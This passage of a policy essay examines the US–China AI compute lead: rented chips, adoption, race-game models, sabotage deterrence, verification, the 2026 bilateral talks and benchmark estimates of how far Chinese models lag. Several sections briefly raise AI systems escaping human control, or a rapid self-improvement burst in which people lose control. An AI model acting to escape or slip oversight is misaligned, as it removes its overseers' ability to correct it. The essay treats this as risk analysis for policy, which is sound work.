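The leader's advantage also depends on whether further improvement is worthwhile. Classifiers of handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth having. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up when models approach such a ceiling. Running more copies of a model also stops helping at some point. If a million copies can do all the translation a country needs, another ten million add nothing. In direct contests such as financial trading, however, even a small advantage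 can bring large rewards.

So Heim's argument is strongest where demand for AI work is practically unlimited, or where the two countries compete directly. That probably includes research, parts of cyber defence and military planning, but not customer service.

### Rented chips and Chinese chips

Counting chips by location misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate, about a million are rented, more than China had from any other single source:

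| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents (median) |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

The rented share is also the least certain, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. A colleague's separate estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is also 2.8 million, but it is based on how much compute China's models need instead of the supply of chips. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

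If rented chips add more than half to what China has at home, Epoch AI's ratio of seven to one becomes about four and a half to one. This figure is rough because the two estimates use different methods and American companies also use chips abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia. One reader of the article thought Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. If so, the rented chips are better suited to serving foreign customers than Chinese ones.

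Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. Carnegie pointed out in May that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. The November rule covers new chip sales, so unless Washington also finds a way to undo existing contracts, Chinese customers could keep using some of this compute into the 2030s. The advantage Heim describes therefore depends on controlling who uses the chips, which is harder than controlling who buys them.

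Chinese-made chips are a slower threat. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and should reach 141,000 by early 2028. It now has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI calculates that even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

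If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output in 2028 would be about 3.2% of Nvidia's measured by memory speed, compared with 1% measured by arithmetic. Huawei also connects far more chips into a single system than Nvidia does, which could suit models that spread their work across many processors. But its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan has claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of that claim as an open question.

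Electricity could also narrow the American lead, because chips can't run models without power. Chan told Congress that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Meanwhile, American AI companies warn of a growing shortage of power for new data centres. But the evidence suggests that this decade China will have more trouble getting chips than the United States will have powering its own.

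### Cheap models and slow adoption

Some critics accept the figures for compute but doubt that a lead in compute determines who benefits from AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are quickly becoming interchangeable, and that Chinese ones come within a few percent of the American frontier at about a tenth of the API price. If a tenth of the price meant a tenth of the compute, an 11-to-1 advantage would shrink to 1.1 to 1. Prices exaggerate the difference in compute, because American companies charge more than their models cost to run and spend the surplus on research. But Chinese developers have worked hard to reduce running costs. Chan describes models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and others that store numbers less precisely to save memory.

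Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. This is good evidence that many developers like Chinese models, but downloads don't measure use. A company can download a model and never run it, or download it once and run it a billion times. When an American company runs Qwen on American chips, Alibaba gains influence and perhaps future customers, but China can't run any more copies than before.

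Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Part of that gap reflects the Chinese firms' low prices and free models, so their revenue understates how much people use their models. But higher revenue still gives OpenAI and Anthropic more money to buy the next generation of chips.

Slow adoption is a more serious problem for Heim's argument, as he partly concedes when he says the American advantage will matter "if leveraged strategically". A hospital that could use AI to schedule operations still has to connect it to patient records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade the staff to trust it. Until then, the chips that could have done the work are idle or doing something less valuable. If American organisations put 30% of their capacity to good use and Chinese ones 90%, an 11-to-1 advantage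 in compute again comes to about 3.7 to 1. If the Chinese models also needed only a third as much compute to run, the advantage would almost disappear. These percentages are invented, but the two effects multiply, so neither has to be extreme to remove most of the advantage.

According to Chan, Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI first than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government services. China has strengths in this area that chip counts don't measure. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China's supply chains for batteries, sensors and electric vehicles make it easier to build more.

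However, a shortage of inference capacity would mean that few American chips are idle, and high prices push them towards work that people value. China's factories also need chips to run their models, so the limit Heim describes may hold China back despite its skill at adoption. The American lead in compute looks to me like a real advantage that could last for years, but differences in adoption could easily halve it.

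### Dangerous uses that need few copies

Some uses of AI need so few copies of a model that the total number a country can run hardly matters. A country that runs 50 million copies and one that runs five million can both spare a thousand to search for weaknesses in a power grid's software. A criminal group might need only a handful. If the necessary skill has leaked, a shortage of chips doesn't prevent these uses.

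Extra copies may still help the defender in cybersecurity, where AI can find and repair the same flaws that attackers look for. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, warning that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. Specialised models for such work can also need little compute to train. AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year, so a lead in computing power would do little to stop a rival from training a model of that size.

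## The case for cooperation and defence when capabilities spread quickly

A lead in computing power doesn't protect a hospital from a criminal group that needs only a few copies of a model. Some people therefore want to plan for rivals and criminals getting each dangerous capability soon after the leaders do. They recommend building defences, agreeing on limits with China, or both. Leakage through APIs seems to strengthen their case, because it makes a lead harder to keep, but it also makes some of their proposals harder to carry out.

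### Preparing before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues for defence in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could soon help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, and that the world isn't ready to stop them. But she doubts that governments can keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely.

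Toner, like Pilz and colleagues, points out that any given level of ability soon becomes cheaper to reach. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A government can monitor the few companies at the frontier, but not everyone with a laptop. Toner imagines a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

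She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or build the newest models into defensive software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of a powerful model to find and repair flaws, is an attempt to use such a buffer.

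Leakage shortens the buffer between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to open-weight models. Suppose testers recognise such a capability in January and expect an open-weight model to have it a year later. If distillation brings that model forward to September, defenders have eight months to prepare instead of 12. Governments could recover the lost time by slowing the leak or by recognising the next danger four months earlier. Toner supports modest delays as well as better forecasting, so a lead of a few months has some value in her view even if rivals always catch up.

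She doesn't promise that this will work. If progress is very fast, several new threats could arrive at once, and a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument also leaves out the danger that AI systems escape human control. Societies have long experience of adapting to tools that help criminals, but none of adapting to machines smarter than people. So adaptation buffers can't replace the months of alignment work in Greenblatt's Plan C.

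### Defences that work whoever has the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a strategy that relies even less on a lead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do great harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

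They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman's request from a fraudster's, but a spam filter can still catch the fraud. The filter works equally well whether the email came from Claude or from a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers, so leakage does little damage to this strategy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling who gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such controls also hinder beneficial uses.

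*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to produce. They consider AI nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Distillation supports their view, since export controls on chips don't stop a model's answers from leaving through an API.

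But chips are still a chokepoint for the largest projects. Toner thinks export controls can't stop someone from running eight processors in a basement, but could limit how many developers can build the enormous clusters needed at the frontier.

Slow adoption is also less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor's account of gradual change suggests. Organisations that are slow to use AI will also be slow to use it for defence, while a criminal group can switch to a new tool in a week.

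### When rivals are nearly level

Better defences wouldn't stop companies or governments from cutting corners on safety to build very powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that temptation. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

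A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and nothing if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is then roughly its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it expects $s(1-e)$. Cutting corners pays when

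$$s-\Delta>s(1-e),\quad\text{or}\quad s>\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader therefore chooses $s=\Delta/e$, or complete safety if $\Delta$ is at least $e$. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If leakage reduces the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. When the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

But enmity ($e$) matters as much as the lead ($\Delta$). With a lead of only 0.1, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.1 makes complete safety possible again, so better relations can make up for a shorter lead. Leakage might even reduce enmity, because a country that can soon copy the winner has less to fear from losing. If leakage halves both the lead and the enmity, the leader is just as safe as before.

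Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for maximum enmity ($e=1$) and $\mu=2$:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The absolute numbers mean little, but adding competitors clearly makes this race more dangerous, and knowing a rival's position can too. Selling a model through an API brings both problems, because buyers can learn from the model's answers and measure the seller's lead.

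Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the better firm's model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race when this risk is low, restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high, and either is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

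The difference comes from what the players can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they mainly use information to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, as governments would under an agreement, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Companies that worry about leakage therefore face an awkward choice, because keeping their best models in-house leaves rivals with nothing to copy but also unable to tell how far ahead the companies are.

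### Why a race to superintelligence may be self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want America to race: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might keep pace by stealing the results, in which case the United States would gain little, or, if it couldn't steal them, it might attack the project before the Americans finished.

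Buying answers through an API has a similar but weaker effect on the prize. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could pull decisively ahead through gradual progress, because its methods would spread and its rivals would see defeat coming. They think only a very rapid jump in capability is likely to bring such an advantage, and that is also when people are most likely to lose control of the system.

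Leakage through APIs probably matters least during a sudden burst of recursive self-improvement, when a company may keep its newest models to itself. So leakage undermines the hope of winning gradually more than the hope of winning through such a burst.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, both countries get 10 points if they hold back and 1 if they race. A country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the other country holds back, a country should hold back when

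$$10p>2p+(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ must be greater than one in nine, or about 11%. This is why they think a treaty could work with imperfect verification.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a country gets 2 points for winning the race by racing alone. If winning is worth 9 points instead, each country has to be at least 50% confident that the other will cooperate. If leakage then reduces the value of winning to 6, 20% confidence is enough. If winning is worth more than 10, racing is always the better choice, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore most persuasive to leaders who already believe that winning would be nearly as dangerous as losing.

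*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a similar calculation for a game in which two players each commit to developing AI either safely or unsafely. If the risk of disaster from unsafe development is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is that both develop unsafely. Above about 92%, the only stable outcome is that both develop safely, and between those figures either can happen. The thresholds depend on the game's payoffs, but they suggest that restraint may require leaders to believe the risk is very large.

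Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that even a government that cares only about survival might race. If American leaders put the chance of losing control of their own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if they don't at 20%, they would go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10%. Leakage could help a little, because Chinese developers who rely on American models would slow down when the Americans did.

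*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so American racing could provoke the competition it is meant to win. These arguments don't rule out trying to keep a general lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can seek a technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

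### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to prevent countries from racing to build AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with secret cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. Because data centres are easy to damage, each country would expect such a bid to fail and so wouldn't attempt it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position. The three also propose keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, the part of their strategy that Toner criticises.

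At first, leakage weakens the incentive for sabotage. A country that can copy its rival's models has less reason to attack the rival's data centres, and an attack might deprive its own developers of the best models they can learn from. Once a capability has spread, sabotage also becomes less effective, because destroying one project no longer eliminates the capability. And as leakage brings more countries close to the frontier, each of them has more projects to monitor.

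Deterrence also requires rivals to recognise a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are unreliable. They mention the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that wrongly feared a first strike could be quick to attack in a crisis. Deterrence by sabotage could easily cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

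### Bargaining from strength or from parity

Anthropic argues that safety talks with China will go best while the United States has a large lead. There is good reason to think that a stronger country gets better terms. Suppose a deal is worth 100 points to the two countries together, and they split equally whatever it adds to their combined total without a deal. If the United States would get 50 without a deal and China 10, the deal adds 40, so the United States ends up with 70 and China with 30. If leakage changes the no-deal figures to 35 and 25, the deal still adds 40, but the United States ends up with 55 and China with 45.

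In this example, the United States loses 15 points because of leakage, but the deal stays just as worthwhile for the two countries together. The timing is harder, because a Chinese government that expects to get 45 next year has little reason to accept 30 now.

Fudenberg and Koh provide some support for bargaining from parity. In the pattern of restraint they study, the leader may pause, but a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. When the firms are level, both hold back unless they are already too far ahead of safety research. If countries behave the same way, a large American lead would give Washington room to be careful but wouldn't persuade Beijing to slow down. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, the danger is greatest when teams are level, so parity is probably safer only if rivals can observe and respond to each other's moves.

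Even if leakage makes access to American models a weak incentive, the United States could still offer to relax its chip controls, if it were willing to. According to Asia Times, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" because the United States wouldn't compromise on technology or export controls. Amodei's version of cooperation keeps the controls in place, so it would have to offer China something else.

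### What inspectors could check

An agreement to slow down is much less useful if either country can secretly break it. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma that has prevented many arms control treaties. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but the country won't give them access that would reveal its military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that have similar civilian and military uses and are found throughout the economy. General-purpose AI is such a technology, so Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed.

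Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a ban on building superintelligence. They expect that building it would require enormous data centres that other countries could see from outside, and whistleblowers, independent auditors and features built into chips could provide further evidence. That was a reasonable view in late 2024, but a satellite photograph doesn't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers with an old one. They also warned that verification would become harder if developers spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

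Distillation is even harder to detect. By the earlier estimate, training on 400 billion tokens of copied answers would take about three days on a thousand H100s, and inspectors would have little hope of noticing a run that small. They have a better chance of finding the very large projects that advance the frontier. Toner is also pessimistic about using features built into chips against terrorists, but thinks the features might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

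An agreement is also more likely to be broken when it has more parties. If each party has a 95% chance of complying for a year, there is a 90% chance that both parties to a two-party agreement comply, but only a 60% chance that all ten parties to a larger one do. For now, the shortage of chips keeps the number of frontier developers small, and the US and Chinese governments have authority over most of them. Those governments have much less control over someone in a third country who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further.

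### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

The US and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. AI was already a major topic when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators had discussed AI during consultations on economics and trade. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials meeting in New York had talked about sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

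Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements from both sides. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November", while China's State Council said "in November".

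The American statement uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese one uses AI. The difference is one of vocabulary, since Trump ordered the change of name, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two agreements. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson repeated that Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue, as Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported.

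None of these statements limits what either country may build. Having an official to call could still make a real difference if, for example, AI agents from one country attacked the other's power grid and each government suspected the other of ordering it. This contact is useful however large the lead is, and neither side has to reveal how good its models are.

The United States and China were still developing the alert channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), which also reported plans to exchange good practices for testing advanced models. Shared testing methods would be a small step towards verification, since inspectors would need an agreed way to measure what a model can do.

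Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders may produce "a channel rather than a process". A process would need agencies on both sides that can test models, decide which results are dangerous, and get the rest of their governments to act. An earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, ran into a basic difficulty. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra (now at Anthropic) and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch.

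Brookings also says the new dialogue has to deal with open models, Chinese access to American models and the chip controls. Open models will be particularly hard to handle through a channel between two governments. If a criminal group in a third country uses a modified version of Kimi K3 in a cyberattack, Beijing can pass on a warning, but neither Beijing nor Moonshot can switch the model off.

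## How far ahead American models are

A government that wants to pause, bargain or prepare its defences needs to know how many months of lead it has, but estimates depend heavily on the tests and definitions used. In July 2026, estimates of how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the American frontier ranged from a couple of weeks to six months.

### From scores to months

To turn a test score into a lead, one asks when an American model first did as well as the Chinese model does now. That requires a common scale, because models from different years have often taken different tests. Most tests stop being useful within a few years or even months, once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to join many tests into one scale, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest version, a model with ability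 $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

Software then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if enough other models took both tests.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI gives 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. No earlier American flagship has exactly that score. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153.5. K2.6 came out 8.4 months after GPT-5 and 5.0 months after Gemini 3 Pro. If American models had improved steadily between those two releases, they would have passed 151.6 in late September 2025, which would put them 6.8 months ahead of K2.6.

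Matching a foreign model to the next weaker American one overestimates the American lead, and matching it to the next stronger one underestimates it. Some analysts avoid this choice by fitting a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines. This reduces the influence of any single release, but it can hide a real breakthrough.

These gaps are all backward-looking. A forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. When K2.6 came out, the best American model was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March with a score of 157.7 points. Moonshot's best score had risen by about 1.2 points a month since January. At that pace, Moonshot would match GPT-5.4 Pro in mid-September, 6.4 months after its release.

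The two kinds of gap differ when the countries advance at different speeds. Suppose China is $D$ points behind, American models gain $g$ points a month and Chinese models gain $r$. Then

$$\text{backward gap}=\frac{D}{g},\qquad \text{forward gap}=\frac{D}{r}.$$

If China is six points behind and gains 0.75 points a month while the United States gains one, the United States was at China's current level six months ago, and China will reach the current American level in eight months. Most published figures give the first number, the backward gap, because it needs no forecast. The second, the forward gap, is more useful to someone planning a pause.

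These estimates are not very precise. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, wide enough to include the scores of both the small GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, a flagship released three days after K2.6. Much of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so the estimates of the lead in months are less uncertain than the individual scores. Still, a difference of a few weeks between two estimates means little.

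### Measurements before Kimi K3

Epoch AI found, using data up to December 2025, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which were mostly Chinese, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

Four months may be too low an estimate of the American lead. Epoch AI also puts the average gap in that period at eight points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

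The American government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American ones. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

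In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5. CAISI committed itself to its tests before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that an American agency, in the same department that runs the export controls, chose tests that favour American models. Some of the tests were also private, so no developer could have prepared for those.

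In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking skills equal to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a four-month gap in hacking on short tasks that test particular skills. On simulated attacks against whole networks, where the model has to plan and carry out many steps by itself, GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

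### The argument over Kimi K3

Until July, according to Axios, American AI leaders and officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then Moonshot announced K3. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked K3 third in the world, with the top three models within three points of one another. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

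The most careful reply, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), measured K3's lag in several ways. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which came out 1.6 and 1.2 months before it. The gap between the trend lines was 2.9 months. On a preliminary ECI score, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 months between the trend lines. The forward-looking gap was roughly nine to 11 months.

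The two indexes disagree mainly because they give weight to different skills. Agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which the company had reweighted towards agentic tasks a month earlier. K3 was very good at both. Besides its lead in front-end coding, it was among the best at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

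Moonshot's own list of 35 tests was skewed the same way. Two thirds measured vision or agentic skills, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents. Even so, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35.

A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered one of the missing subjects, cyber capabilities. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the leading American models. Those models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

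K3 finished that attack once in ten attempts, so it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network without help. But a model only weeks behind in general ability should have done much better. K3 had caught up in some kinds of coding but was still months behind in most other things.

### Familiar tests and new ones

Chinese models also tend to do worse, relative to American ones, on tests their developers haven't seen. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show this well:

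| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Repairing real software (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the private test, it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8.

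Secrecy may not be the only reason for this. The mathematics and science tests are now so easy for these models that their scores can hardly differ. Rewriting a whole program also takes longer than answering a question, and Chinese models seem to fall further behind on long tasks.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) allows a cleaner comparison because it has new questions every year, and the 2025 exam was about as hard for people as the 2024 one. In one set of results, the scores of seven Chinese models fell by an average of 21% from the 2024 exam to the 2025 one, while those of 12 Western models fell by 10%. A version of Kimi K2 dropped from 69.6% to 49.5%, and OpenAI's o3 only from 90.3% to 88.3%.

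However, Alibaba's Qwen3 lost just two points. A second set of results shows a smaller difference, with losses of 19% and 16%, and a third shows almost none. These results don't prove that Chinese companies train on exam questions, because a model can also do well on a familiar test by practising on similar problems. That is legitimate, but it makes the model look more capable than it is on other tasks. These models are also more than a year old, so CAISI's private test is a better guide to the present.

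The same issue came up when Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October 2026. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points on the new version, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon have 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47 and ranks 12th, down from fourth on the old version.

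Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability now each make up a quarter of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At least a fifth of the total comes from private tasks, including business projects that run over several simulated weeks and have thousands of source files. Qi thinks the new tests reveal weaknesses that the old ones missed, which fits CAISI's findings. But 18 points on the new index can't be compared with three points on the old one, and converting the 18 points into months would require scores for older American models on the same tasks.

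### Models that outsiders can't use

Nearly all of these measurements count from a model's public release, but American companies often have better models that they haven't yet released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got access on 7 April, and the public could buy the comparable Fable 5 only from 9 June. Counting from internal use would add three and a half months to the American lead at that level of ability.

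Chinese companies also finish their models before they release them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays should count. Nobody outside the companies knows how large that difference is. The blogger suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to it. Safety concerns may sometimes add much more, as when Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking abilities.

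Other testing choices push the estimates in both directions. CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so its scores reflect what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adjust its set-up to improve their performance. Small adjustments can matter, as GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

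### Whether the gap is widening

The table collects the main estimates that give a gap in months.

| Source and date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, data to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in early 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 |
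| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 (trend 2.9) |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 (trend 6.1) |
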